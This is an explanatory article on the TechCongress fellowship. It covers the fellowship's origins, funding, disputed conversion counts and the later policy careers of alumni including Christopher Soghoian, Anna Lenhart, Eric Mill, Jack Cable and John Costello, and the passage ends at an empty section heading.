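# Notable TechCongress alumni and their later policy careers

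## What TechCongress does and what it claims for its alumni

TechCongress is a nonprofit organisation in Washington that pays technologists to work in the US Congress for about a year. Its Congressional Innovation Fellows work either in the personal office of a senator or representative or on the staff of a committee. Like other congressional aides, they brief the member, meet lobbyists and constituents, prepare hearings, and draft letters and occasionally bills. The first two fellows started in 2016, and close to 140 have now served. TechCongress presents the fellowship as a talent pipeline that keeps technologists in public policy after the year ends.

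### Origins, selection and pay

Travis Moore founded TechCongress in 2015 after six years working for Henry Waxman, a Democratic representative from California. As legislative director, he had to work out Waxman's position on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, and nobody in the building could answer his technical questions. Moore recalls in Bordelon's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023), written for Politico, that he turned to a big technology company instead, which left him "deeply uncomfortable". Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and by 2015, according to TechCongress, seven of some 3,500 legislative staff had formal training in technology. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that Moore modelled TechCongress on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows, a programme that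 brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year.

Moore held his first meetings in January 2015 but did not have enough money to start until November. A crowdfunding campaign raised about $8,000, but the Washington Post profile that followed mattered more. Moore says in *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a case study by Siegel Family Endowment, one of his funders, that the profile helped him gain access to the Ford Foundation and New America, the think tank that then housed the programme. TechCongress became a separate organisation in 2021.

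The first call for applications drew 213 people, two of whom got places, according to TechCongress' *Selections*. Today reviewers score anonymised applications on motivation, qualifications and the ability to explain technology to laypeople. Two interviews and reference checks follow, according to TechCongress' *Selection Timeline*. Moore said in Bannan's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (2021), an interview for New America, that applicants must also have a vision of how they will use the fellowship to reshape their careers.

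Under the 2027 terms in TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, early-career fellows, who have two to six years' experience, serve ten months at $6,500 a month, an annual rate of $78,000. Senior fellows serve twelve months, and in April 2024 their stipend was $100,600 a year. The host office pays nothing because ethics rules forbid it to contribute. After a three-week orientation, TechCongress sends the fellows' biographies to offices in both chambers, and fellows also contact offices themselves. Each office interviews and makes offers as it would for any fellow, and TechCongress does not have to approve the match.

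TechCongress's classes grew from two fellows in 2016 to four in 2017 and seven in 2018, according to WorkScoop's *TechCongress welcomes new innovation fellows to Capitol Hill*. By 2022 it was running two classes of ten a year. It went back to a single class in 2024, then placed 14 fellows in 2025 and 15 in 2026. TechCongress has also come to define "technologist" more broadly. Early classes came from science and engineering, but Khan writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that later ones have included journalists, geneticists and economists.

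### From a free fellow to a permanent post

TechCongress's theory of change is that an office will take a fellow at no cost, see what a technologist can do for it, and create a permanent technology post. For TechCongress, the clearest success is a conversion, in which Congress hires the fellow as permanent staff. David Shorr, who evaluated the programme for Moore, set out this reasoning in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018).

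Moore told Siegel Family Endowment that he originally planned to have technologists work on some hard problems and then send them back to industry. He changed the plan when he saw how long fellows took to become useful. He now says, without offering any measurement, that a fellow's output triples each year, so a fellow who produces one unit of work in the fellowship year produces 27 in the fourth.

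The Hewlett Foundation, one of TechCongress's funders, sets a higher bar in its grant description *New America* (2019), which defines success as Congress finding and hiring its own technologists and no longer needing TechCongress. A conversion is only weak evidence of that, because it shows that an office values one fellow it already knows. It would be much stronger evidence if the fellow later left and the office looked for another technologist.

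"Pipeline" can mean at least three things: placement (technologists served in Congress), retention (they stayed in public policy afterwards) or causation (they would not have stayed without the programme). TechCongress combines these when it writes in *About Us* that the fellowship gives people a platform in Washington and that "as a result" over two-thirds of them stay in the public sector.

Fellows' placements are on record, and an outsider can check retention name by name once it is clear what counts. Moore has counted generously, including alumni at Microsoft and Google among his examples for Bannan. It is much harder to show that the fellowship caused alumni's later careers. TechCongress picks people partly for having a plan to turn the year into a career, and some of them would surely have found another way into policy. TechCongress' *Upskilling Government with Tech Talent* quotes Victoria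 Houed, a 2020 fellow, as saying that she would never have had her time under Speaker Nancy Pelosi without the programme. That is no doubt true, but she had applied hoping to work on consumer protection, so her interest in policy came first. Finalists whom TechCongress turned down would make a fair comparison group, and there must be plenty of them with 200 to 300 applications a cycle, but none of its published counts uses them.

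### The counts

| Date | Fellows placed | Hired by Congress | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 6 (classes of 2016 and 2017) | 2 | 33% |
| 2022 | 65 | 15 to about 20 | 23–31% |
| Late 2023 | about 95 | just under 30 | about 30% |
| Mid-2025 | 123 | 30 | 24% |
| December 2025 | 130 | 35 | 27% |

The two early hires were Christopher Soghoian, in Senator Ron Wyden's office, and Sunmin Kim, in Senator Brian Schatz's. Two out of six matches the one-third rate that TechCongress adopted as its target in 2022, when the Knight Foundation gave it $2.5 million. But with only six people, one different decision would have changed the rate by 17 percentage points. In their reports on the Knight grant, MeriTalk put the number of fellows hired by then at 15, and FedScoop put it at about 20.

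Most of the placement figures agree. TechCongress' class lists up to June 2023 have 95 entries, which is consistent with its totals for earlier years. The figures for 2025 are less consistent. In the middle of that year, after the 2025 class had started, TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* gave 123. The December figure was 130, although TechCongress had announced no new class in between. Roll Call's column of February 2026 has 140, and a few months later Khan wrote "nearly 140". Adding the 15 fellows of 2026 to 123 gives 138, which fits Khan's figure, while adding them to 130 gives 145, which is too high. So 123 looks like the careful count and 130 like a generous rounding. The choice barely changes the conversion rate, since 35 hires are 28% of 123 and 27% of 130.

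TechCongress' December 2025 post *From Fellows to Staffers* says that 30 fellows had moved on "to become" congressional staffers, and that five more brought the number of alumni "serving as staffers" to 35. The wording leaves it unclear whether the 35 includes fellows who have since left Congress. It probably does, because six months earlier TechCongress had written that 30 fellows "have converted", and adding five to that gives 35 only if nobody who left is subtracted. In that case, fewer than 35 serve now, perhaps far fewer, and TechCongress has not given the number.

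However, Siegel Family Endowment had already credited TechCongress with just under 30 technologists on congressional staff in autumn 2023. The figure had hardly changed by mid-2025, although the class of 2024 had finished by then. Either Congress hired almost nobody from that class, departures offset new hires, or nobody had updated the number. The class of 2025 did better, with five of its 14 fellows (36%) taking staff jobs.

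The programme has fallen short of its own goals. It wanted 24 fellows a year and about 60 technologists on congressional staff by 2026, the number Moore thought necessary for one to be present whenever Congress discusses a policy. Congress has hired 35 fellows so far, and hiring all 15 of the 2026 fellows would bring the total to only 50. The 35 hires are still five times the number of technically trained staff that TechCongress counted in all of Congress in 2015, though some of them may have since left.

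The claim that over two-thirds stay in the public sector has no comparable support. Two-thirds of 130 is about 87 people, so besides the 35 staffers, about 50 others must have gone to federal agencies, the White House, or state and local government. TechCongress does not list them beside the claim or explain how long a person has to stay to count.

### The 2018 evaluation

Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior staff who supervised them (four Democrats and three Republicans). The fellows were both members of the 2016 class, three of the four from 2017, and five who were only about three months into their terms.

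He asked each fellow which tools they had used to get something done. Seven named letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had staffed hearings, and five mentioned office meetings, where they could tell when a visiting lobbyist's technical claims were wrong. Only two had worked on bills. Letters are easy to learn to write and quick to send, while a bill can take longer than a fellowship lasts. The fellows disagreed about what letters achieve. One thought they shamed recipients into acting, and another thought an office that really cared should legislate.

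One of the fellows with the most policy experience doubted that engineering had much to do with success. This fellow credited being "an activist more than a technologist", and thought that breaking a problem into pieces small enough to act on mattered more than deep expertise. Shorr partly agreed, and advised TechCongress to include one or two people with policy backgrounds in every class, but pointed out that there are too few of them to fill a programme. If seasoned advocates do best on the Hill, the alumni with the most impressive later careers may be those who needed the fellowship least, which makes it harder to argue that the fellowship led to those careers.

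Lower pay can discourage former fellows from working in government. One who had wanted to stay in Congress told Shorr that they would still consider returning to public service despite a significant pay cut. Technologists who go back to industry after the fellowship may still be interested in government, and a count of alumni in public service taken soon afterwards will miss any who return later.

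Shorr writes that the project did not focus on judging performance or probing for weakness, and he put some suggested course corrections in a separate, confidential report. Yet he also calls the programme's overall success "clearly evident", citing among other things the satisfaction of fellows and hosts and the two conversions. Everyone he interviewed had taken part in the programme. The closest thing to a comparison came from two supervisors who preferred the office work of TechCongress fellows to that of some fellows they had known from other schemes. Without a comparison group, the evaluation is a good guide to fellows' daily work but offers very little evidence on whether the fellowship changed their careers.

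### Outside money

Host offices pay nothing for their fellows, so the money comes from elsewhere, and critics of congressional fellowships worry about who provides it. Bordelon's article was mainly about a different programme, a group of AI fellows at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) whose funders included Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, and its sharpest accusations of conflict of interest concern that kind of funding. But he also discussed TechCongress as part of the same field, and noted that its first funder was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. More recently, Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) named TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship as examples, and reported that some critics think such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry.

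Moore answers that TechCongress no longer has those early ties. It takes no corporate money, its rules limit any one funder to a quarter of the budget, and funders have no say over who becomes a fellow or where fellows serve. Its known funders are foundations, including Knight, Ford, Hewlett and Packard. It also turns away applicants who want to work on a single technology, such as crypto. Moore also argues that people who understand technology are better at resisting industry pressure, which is consistent with what Shorr heard about meetings with lobbyists.

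InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*, a profile from a conservative research group, raises a different suspicion by emphasizing Moore's career among Democrats. TechCongress says it serves the two parties equally. Of the 15 placements listed in its *Where They're Serving*, eight were with Democrats, six were with Republicans, and one was with the House Appropriations Committee, with no party given.

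A more serious worry is that fellows stand in for paid staff, which would reverse the programme's theory of change, because an office that can get a technologist for free has less reason to create a post for one. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Bordelon that technology fellows typically leave within a year or two, and that rotating people through does not really address the lack of expertise. TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* says that fellows should not do the work of a full-time employee, and that for this reason the organisation does not place fellows in the same office in consecutive years. Its own class lists show fellows with Wyden in the classes of 2021, January 2022 and January 2023, so either the rule is newer than that or TechCongress has made exceptions. Wyden's office had also hired a former fellow, however, which does not fit the criticism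 well.

Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of fellows would like to stay in Congress but just under a third can, which he blamed on tight staff budgets. If he is right, many offices that lose a fellow already want a technologist but can't afford to hire one.

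## Fellows hired as permanent congressional staff

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, found the money to hire Christopher Soghoian after his fellowship in Wyden's office. Soghoian was still working for Wyden in September 2026, at least eight years later. Soghoian's work is unusually easy to follow because Wyden publishes letters to agencies that end with the name of an aide to contact.

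### Christopher Soghoian

Before TechCongress picked him, Soghoian was the first in-house technologist in the Federal Trade Commission's privacy division, where he worked on investigations of Facebook, Twitter, MySpace and Netflix in 2009 and 2010. In 2012 he finished a doctorate on the role of internet and phone companies in police surveillance of their customers. From then until 2016 he was principal technologist on speech, privacy and technology at the American Civil Liberties Union, according to the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Chris Soghoian*.

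Much of that job was publicity. In *Christopher Soghoian*, an IEEE Spectrum profile from those years, Soghoian estimated that he spent 10 to 20 per cent of his day talking to reporters. He had also long been interested in default settings, which most people never change. In 2009 he helped write an open letter asking Google to encrypt Gmail connections by default. Google did so seven months later, though it said it had already been considering the change.

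Soghoian worked for Wyden on cybersecurity and surveillance as a fellow, according to TechCongress' *Christopher Soghoian*, and his permanent post, senior adviser for privacy and cybersecurity, covers the same subjects. He is a very good example of a fellow who stayed in Congress, but his case is poor evidence that the fellowship caused his policy career, because he had worked on technology policy since 2009 and would probably have continued somewhere without TechCongress.

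His name at the foot of a letter shows that he was handling the matter, but not that he found the flaw or wrote the text. With that caveat, a dispute with Microsoft is worth following in full.

Windows networks use Kerberos, in which a central server, the domain controller, issues tickets that let users reach services such as databases. Any logged-in user can ask for a ticket, and the server encrypts part of it with a key made from the password of the account that runs the service. In an attack called Kerberoasting, an intruder who controls one ordinary computer collects these tickets and guesses passwords offline until one works. Guessing is much easier if the ticket uses RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s. Windows also supported a far stronger method, but by default its servers still answered requests that used RC4.

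In February 2024, a contractor for Ascension, a large non-profit hospital system, clicked a malicious link in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Hackers got into the contractor's laptop, used Kerberoasting to take over privileged accounts, sent ransomware to thousands of computers and stole the data of 5.6 million patients. Wyden (2025) gave this account in a letter to the FTC, based on what Ascension had told his staff, and named Soghoian as the contact.

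Wyden's staff spoke to senior Microsoft officials on 29 July 2024 and asked for a warning in plain English that executives would understand. On the afternoon of Friday, 11 October, Microsoft instead published a highly technical blog post that told customers how to protect themselves and promised an update that would disable RC4. The update had still not arrived on 10 September 2025, when Wyden asked the FTC to investigate Microsoft for "gross cybersecurity negligence".

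The documented response came from Microsoft, which announced before the end of 2025 that it would change the default encryption type by mid-2026 for service accounts without one of their own, and cited Kerberoasting as a reason. Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* sets out the stages. Updates from January 2026 let administrators switch on the blocking of RC4, and the April update switched it on automatically but let them reverse it. The July update removed that option, as Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026) told customers on 14 July.

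The blog post is easier to credit to Wyden's office than the change to the default. It came less than eleven weeks after a direct request, and Wyden wrote in his letter that Microsoft was acting on that request, though this is only his account. Microsoft had promised to change the default almost a year before the FTC letter, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had been telling hospitals to disable RC4 since December 2023. In *Microsoft Is Finally Killing RC4*, Schneier mentions the letter alongside the decision and notes that the attack had been known since 2014. The letter may well have sped up a change Microsoft had already promised.

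In a second case, in May 2025, Wyden asked the Justice Department to investigate TeleMessage, whose modified version of the messaging app Signal the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, had used at a cabinet meeting. The letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2025), which also names Soghoian, relies on an outside expert who had read the app's source code. The expert found that the app sent a copy of every message to a server run by TeleMessage, although the company advertised end-to-end encryption, which should prevent it from reading any messages.

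Wyden's office used that technical finding to argue that if TeleMessage had misled federal customers about its encryption, it might have broken the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that defraud the government. TeleMessage had already suspended its services after two hackers broke in, so Wyden's letter did not cause the suspension.

In the latest letter that names Soghoian, dated 2 September 2026, Wyden (2026) asks the National Security Agency to warn people that ordinary virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide browsing by sending it through a provider's server, offer little protection from a foreign government that can watch the internet's main routes. Wyden's office attached a reply in which the Director of National Intelligence's office overlooked this weakness and a memo in which the Congressional Research Service explained it. Few fellows could assemble such material in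 a single year.

### Sunmin Kim

Sunmin Kim, the other early hire, stayed for a much shorter time. She had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had been a technology editor at the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research business. She became a fellow in 2017, according to New America's *Sunmin Kim*, and worked for Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii. TechCongress' *Sunmin Kim* lists her subjects as transport data and the regulation of self-driving vehicles. After the fellowship, Schatz kept her on as a technology policy adviser.

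*Sen. Schatz adviser heads to DoD AI center* (Hetrick, 2020) reported that by February 2020 Sunmin Kim had left to run the policy division of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main body for adopting AI. There she wrote the Defense Department's first plan for putting its responsible AI principles into practice. MITRE's undated biography, *Sunmin Kim*, lists her next post as chief of policy at the Defense Innovation Unit, another Pentagon body.

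Kim moved from journalism to the Senate and then to defence policy, so the fellowship seems to have mattered more to her career than to Soghoian's. She did about two years of staff work for Congress. TechCongress's total of 35 staffers seems to be cumulative, in which case it includes her even though she has left.

### Anna Lenhart

Anna Lenhart also left Congress, after one year as a fellow and two as an aide. She had worked at IBM as a data scientist on federal contracts and led its federal consulting division's work on AI ethics. TechCongress' *Announcing the 2020 Congressional Innovation Fellows* names her as one of six people chosen from 308 applicants.

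She arrived expecting to work on automated decision systems, the software that helps organisations make choices about people. Instead she joined the House antitrust subcommittee, which was investigating Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook under its chairman, David Cicilline. She told Hendrix (2023), in *An Exit Interview with a Hill Staffer*, that the two subjects turned out to overlap. For example, when Amazon's software picks Amazon's own product for the main "buy" button, an automated system is making a choice that worries antitrust lawyers.

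TechCongress says a fellow helped draft the subcommittee's report. Lenhart says her part was research on cloud computing, browsers and the companies' use of rivals' data, much of it done by reading internal documents late at night during the pandemic.

When the fellowship ended in January 2021, Lenhart went to work for Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had just joined the committee that handles privacy and online safety. Lenhart built Trahan's first technology portfolio and worked on the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, a bill to make large platforms disclose more about how they operate. It did not pass, and neither did the main antitrust bills that followed the investigation.

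Lenhart returned to academia in early 2023. She told Hendrix that technology bills fail partly because voters rarely call about them, and partly because new regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, while spending can sometimes pass with 50. She claimed one success, an increase in FTC funding from Congress that helped the agency hire technologists.

### The class of 2025

It is too early to judge the careers of the five fellows hired in 2025, but their jobs show what offices wanted. The table combines TechCongress's list of that year's placements with its announcement of the hires.

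| Fellow | Host office | Permanent post | AI named in portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Sandagata | Sen. Mike Rounds (R) | Policy adviser, Sen. Cynthia Lummis (R) | Yes |
| Dhruv Kathuria | Rep. Jan Schakowsky (D) | Legislative assistant, same office | No |
| Ilona Bodnar | Senate Homeland Security Committee, Democratic staff | Technical policy adviser, same committee | Yes |
| Joshua Chavez | Rep. John McGuire (R) | Legislative assistant, same office | No |
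| Rahul Hebbar | House Foreign Affairs Committee, Republican staff | Professional staff member, same committee | No |

Four of the five fellows stayed in the offices where they had been placed, and one moved to another. Only two have portfolios that explicitly include AI, but Kathuria's includes "emerging technologies" and Hebbar's includes export controls on them, both of which could easily involve AI. Chavez works on defence technology, cybersecurity, telecommunications and trade.

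Working on AI as a fellow did not obviously help people get hired. Eight of the 14 fellows had AI in their placement descriptions. Two of those eight got permanent posts, compared with three of the other six. These numbers are very small, and fellows who knew AI may have had better offers elsewhere.

Lummis had a fellow, Matt Burtell, working on AI and competition policy in 2025, but she then hired Sandagata from another senator's office to cover AI. That suggests she wanted the expertise and not just a person she was used to, though she still found him through TechCongress.

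### Pay, turnover and the number of posts

Committees run the long investigations and write much of the detailed legislation, but they employ far fewer people than they used to. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, reports that House committee staff fell from a peak of 2,233 in 1992 to 1,170 in 2023, the lowest figure in a series that starts in 1977. Most of the fall came in a single year, from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995, after Newt Gingrich, the new Republican Speaker, had promised to cut committee staff by a third. The 689 posts lost that year are about twenty times the total number of fellows Congress has hired from TechCongress.

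Lenhart argues that committees without enough experts fall back on a letter, a press release and a hearing made for social media. Her examples of proper work are the drafting of a national privacy bill in 2022 and the antitrust investigation, which took 16 months and involved collecting nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewing more than 240 people.

Both of her examples come from years when committee staffing was near its lowest, so a small staff can evidently do serious work when a committee concentrates on one subject. Lenhart could fairly reply that a bigger staff would manage more than two such projects in four years. But she attributed the bills' failure more to votes and party leaders than to staffing. More experts would probably help Congress investigate better and draft better bills, but it wouldn't necessarily pass more laws.

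Personal offices have a different problem because the House limits how many people each one can employ, so a technologist has to compete for a place with aides who cover health or veterans. A piece for the Brennan Center for Justice called on Congress to raise this cap. Furnas and LaPira found in *Congressional Capacity Brief* that the House budget for office staff fell by 10 per cent between 2013 and 2017, and that roughly a third of legislative staff had not yet served a full two-year Congress. Those figures are old, but Moore still blamed tight budgets in 2023.

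High turnover creates vacancies, but mostly for generalists. Kathuria, for example, covers labour and manufacturing as well as technology. Lenhart told Hendrix that aides cover so many issues that they often have no time to check whether a lobbyist's argument is true. That workload is a good reason to want specialists, but it also makes it hard for offices to spare a post for one.

Elections are another risk, because the majority party hires most committee staff. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. If Bodnar and Hebbar are still in their posts, her side of the committee will be able to hire more people and his will have to manage with fewer. Technologists on the Democratic side should have plenty of work. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks planned inquiries into AI companies, chips, data centres and surveillance.

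### Offices that recruit for themselves

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting an AI fellow for the Congress that starts in January. This appears to be the first time a House member has directly recruited someone to their personal staff to work only on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Moran told Irwin that in other offices, AI is one of several subjects an aide handles. His fellow will work alongside the legislative aide who already covers AI.

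In June 2026, Moran introduced a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. He has a particular need for such a post because he does not sit on the committees whose staff know most about AI legislation. Irwin writes that other members may follow him. For now, one such post among 435 representatives is better evidence that these posts are rare than that they are becoming common.

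Transformer reported that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. That is about three times the number of TechCongress fellows who have become permanent congressional staff, but the team serves Congress as a whole and cannot advise individual members on how to vote or what to ask for in a negotiation.

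Moran's post comes closer to the Hewlett Foundation's stated goal of having Congress find its own technologists. But it is another fellowship, and he will consider people with backgrounds in AI, policy research, or national security, so he may not hire a technologist.

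## Fellows who went on to federal agencies and the White House

Agencies can adopt rules without a vote in Congress, so a technologist who moves to the executive branch may see results much sooner than one who drafts bills. Eric Mill is the best example among TechCongress alumni. He was the lead author of security rules for federal agencies just over two years after his fellowship ended.

### Eric Mill

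Mill had already worked on government technology for a decade when he became a fellow in February 2019. He says in his online CV that he spent five years at the Sunlight Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes open government, where he built a phone app and a free data feed for following Congress's work. In 2014 he moved to the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings, purchasing and shared technology for the rest of the government. He started as an engineer in 18F, the agency's in-house software team, and finished as deputy director of Login.gov, which lets people use one account for many government websites.

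As a fellow, he advised Senator Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat on the Senate Rules Committee, which oversees federal elections. He questioned voting companies and the agencies responsible for election security, and pressed technology firms to give local election officials more help against misinformation and targeted phishing emails. He then went to Google, where he spent a year running security strategy for the Chrome browser. In March 2021 he joined the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) as senior adviser to the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana.

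OMB published the Federal Zero Trust Strategy in January 2022. Under zero trust, each system checks who a user is and which device they are using before letting them in, even if they are on the office network. The older approach puts a strong barrier around an agency's network and largely trusts whoever is inside, so an intruder who steals one password can often move from system to system.

The strategy turned this idea into specific tasks, most of them due by the end of September 2024. Agencies had to:

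- make staff log in with a method that resists phishing
- keep a full inventory of their devices and run software on them that detects intrusions
- encrypt web traffic and, where possible, the lookups that turn website names into addresses, even inside their own networks
- test their applications as if anyone on the internet could reach them, and accept reports of flaws from outside researchers

The login rule probably matters most. If an employee types a six-digit code into a fake website, the attacker can pass it straight to the real one and get in. A physical security key ties its response to the genuine site's address, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. Under the strategy, agencies also had to stop making people change their passwords regularly or include special characters, because such rules lead people to choose weaker passwords. Perhaps the boldest requirement was that each agency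 make at least one internal system that required a login safely usable over the public internet, without a virtual private network.

Much of this is close to Mill's work at Login.gov and on Chrome, and rather far from voting machines. The fellowship may have taught him how Congress puts pressure on agencies, but he already had the technical knowledge and several years of federal experience. OMB could plausibly have hired him without the fellowship.

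By mid-2020, Mill had gone back to industry as a technologist, and by mid-2021 he was a White House official. He later returned to GSA, the agency he had left for TechCongress, to lead its work on cloud strategy.

### Jack Cable

At OMB, Mill also worked on the security of open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free. Companies and governments rely heavily on open-source code, though volunteers maintain a lot of it. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw that could let attackers take over servers worldwide through Log4j, a free tool that records what a program does. Jack Cable began his fellowship with the Senate Homeland Security Committee the next month, and worked on open-source security there while Mill was at OMB.

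Like Mill, Cable had already worked in government. TechCongress' *Jack Cable* credits him with finding more than 350 vulnerabilities in the systems of companies and the Defense Department. After winning a contest to hack the Air Force, he joined the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's team of technologists. At CISA he led development of Crossfeed, a trial system that scanned election websites and servers across the country for weaknesses. He came to the Senate from the Krebs Stamos Group, a consultancy co-founded by Chris Krebs, a former CISA director.

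Cable drafted the Securing Open Source Software Act, which the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, and its senior Republican, Rob Portman, introduced in September 2022. It would have required CISA to hire open-source experts and publish a method for judging the risk in open-source components. CISA would then have applied the method to federal agencies' software and studied whether operators of critical infrastructure could use the method too. The committee approved the bill within days, but the full Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Peters reintroduced it in 2023 with Josh Hawley, a Republican, and the committee approved it again, but it did not become law.

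The bill had support from both parties and addressed a clear problem, but it did not become law in two Congresses. CISA still did part of what the bill proposed, publishing a plan for open-source security in September 2023. A law would have required CISA to do that work, whereas the agency can drop its own plan when its leaders or budget change.

Cable returned to CISA after the fellowship and worked on Secure by Design, a campaign to make software companies take more responsibility for security instead of leaving it to their customers. In May 2024, CISA launched a pledge with 68 companies, and by January 2025 more than 250 had signed. Each promised to work towards seven goals over the following year, including wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords and fewer of the kinds of flaws that programmers already know how to prevent.

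The pledge was voluntary. Companies decided how to measure and report their progress, and CISA could not penalise a company that made none. Microsoft was one of the first to sign, and it still allowed RC4, an outdated form of encryption, by default when Wyden complained to the FTC 16 months later. This did not break the pledge, because replacing outdated encryption was not one of its seven goals. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence that software became safer. Some companies published reports on their progress, though many of them might have made the same improvements without signing.

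OMB can give agencies orders, so Mill could write requirements with deadlines. CISA has no comparable power over private software companies, and Cable's bill would not have given it any.

Cable later left government and co-founded Corridor, a company that looks for security flaws in code, particularly code written with AI tools. He is still working on the problem that the pledge addressed, but he no longer counts towards TechCongress's share of alumni in the public sector. He had worked at CISA before the fellowship and could well have returned without it, but it seems less likely that he would have drafted a Senate bill.

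### John Costello and Seeyew Mo at the national cyber office

Two former fellows worked at the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in 2021 to coordinate cybersecurity policy across the government. John Costello, who was in TechCongress's first class, helped set up the office.

Before his fellowship, John Costello served in the Navy, with posts in the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* adds that he spoke Mandarin and was founding a nonprofit to study how China uses cyber operations and intelligence. He spent his fellowship with the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee. According to *John Costello*, a biography from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, he then directed cybersecurity strategy, policy and plans at the Department of Homeland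 Security.

John Costello went on to be deputy assistant secretary for intelligence and security at the Commerce Department, where he established the department's capability for intelligence analysis, according to *John Costello* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). He also held senior posts at the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to propose a national cyber strategy. One of its main recommendations was to create a national cyber director. *John Costello Joins National Cyber Director Office as Chief of Staff* (Hoffman, 2021) reported in August 2021 that he had joined the director's new office as chief of staff. He was the first person to hold that post. By June 2023 he had left for CSIS, a think tank, which announced his appointment as deputy director of its AI centre (CSIS, 2023).

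Costello has one of the most impressive records of any alumnus, but his success is also among the easiest to explain without TechCongress. He spoke Mandarin and had experience at the National Security Agency, so he would have had many ways into cybersecurity policy in 2016. The fellowship gave him the time in Congress he lacked, which may have helped him lead the commission's work on legislation.

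Other ONCD hires also had congressional experience. Neal Higgins, a deputy director, had held several senior Senate staff jobs before working at the CIA, according to ONCD's *Office of the National Cyber Director Announces Senior Leadership* (2022). Jennifer Berlin, who handled relations with outside groups, had been press secretary to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, according to ONCD's *Office of the National Cyber Director Announces Appointments Made Since Its Establishment* (2022). The office apparently valued time on the Hill, or at least did not object to it. A software engineer would normally find that experience hard to get, and the fellowship provides it in a year. For people like Costello, this more modest benefit is more believable than the fellowship creating a policy career from nothing.

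Seeyew Mo was a fellow in Senator Mark Warner's office in 2022. He then joined the Office of the National Cyber Director, where he became assistant national cyber director for workforce, training and education. In July 2023 the office published the National Cyber Workforce and Education Strategy, which aimed to teach all Americans basic digital skills, improve cyber education, widen the national cyber workforce and strengthen the federal one. Much of the strategy dealt with employers who required a four-year degree for jobs that people could learn through an apprenticeship or a community college course.

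The government had the most control over its own hiring. In April 2024 the White House announced that it would move the main federal job category for information technology, which covers nearly 100,000 employees, to skills-based hiring. This meant testing applicants' skills and giving less weight to degrees and years of experience. The strategy's other aims depended on schools, companies and local governments, which the federal government could only encourage to act.

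Mo's contribution here is harder to judge than Mill's contribution to the strategy discussed above. A whole office developed the workforce strategy with many agencies, and a job title does not show who had which idea.

### Victoria Houed at the Commerce Department

Before her fellowship, Victoria Houed had much less government experience than Mill, Cable or Costello. She had studied industrial engineering at Purdue University and worked as a software engineer and product manager at the party game company Cards Against Humanity. She had also founded a nonprofit for Black women in technology and helped lead a mayoral campaign's technology team, according to American Democracy Summit's *Victoria Houed*, a speaker biography for a 2023 conference.

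In Speaker Pelosi's office she covered technology in general, including data privacy, antitrust, self-driving vehicles and Section 230, the law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. She then joined Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. There she funded science and technology policy projects and taught people how to promote their ideas to Congress and the executive branch. By the time of the conference she was director of AI policy and strategy at the Commerce Department.

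Her career is the strongest evidence of the five that the fellowship made a difference. She had no federal job before it, and she moved from a games company to the Speaker's office, then to policy philanthropy and a federal post in AI policy. The mayoral campaign shows she was already interested in politics, and Schmidt Futures may have helped her get to Commerce as much as TechCongress did. But Schmidt Futures probably would not have hired her to teach people about Congress if she had never worked there.

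### The FTC and OSTP

No former fellow is confirmed to have taken a job at the FTC. Christopher Soghoian worked there, but before his fellowship. Ben Swartz would be a natural candidate because his experience would be useful at the FTC, but that is not evidence that he worked there. TechCongress' *Ben Swartz* describes a software engineer who fought payment fraud at Google, led engineering teams at the video streaming service Twitch, and persuaded Twitch to take a public position on net neutrality. As a fellow in 2022, he covered digital platforms and data privacy for Senator Alex Padilla.

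No alumnus is confirmed to have worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) either. OSTP (2023) lists everyone who worked there on 2 October 2023, including interns and consultants, and none of the names matches a fellow in TechCongress's class lists up to June 2023. An alumnus who left before that day or arrived after it would not appear on the list.

However, OSTP did have many fellows from other programmes, including two from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, two Presidential Innovation Fellows and two from the US Digital Corps, which recruits early-career technologists. These programmes can place people directly in the executive branch, whereas TechCongress places fellows only in Congress, so a former fellow who wants to work at OSTP has to find another way in.

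### After January 2025

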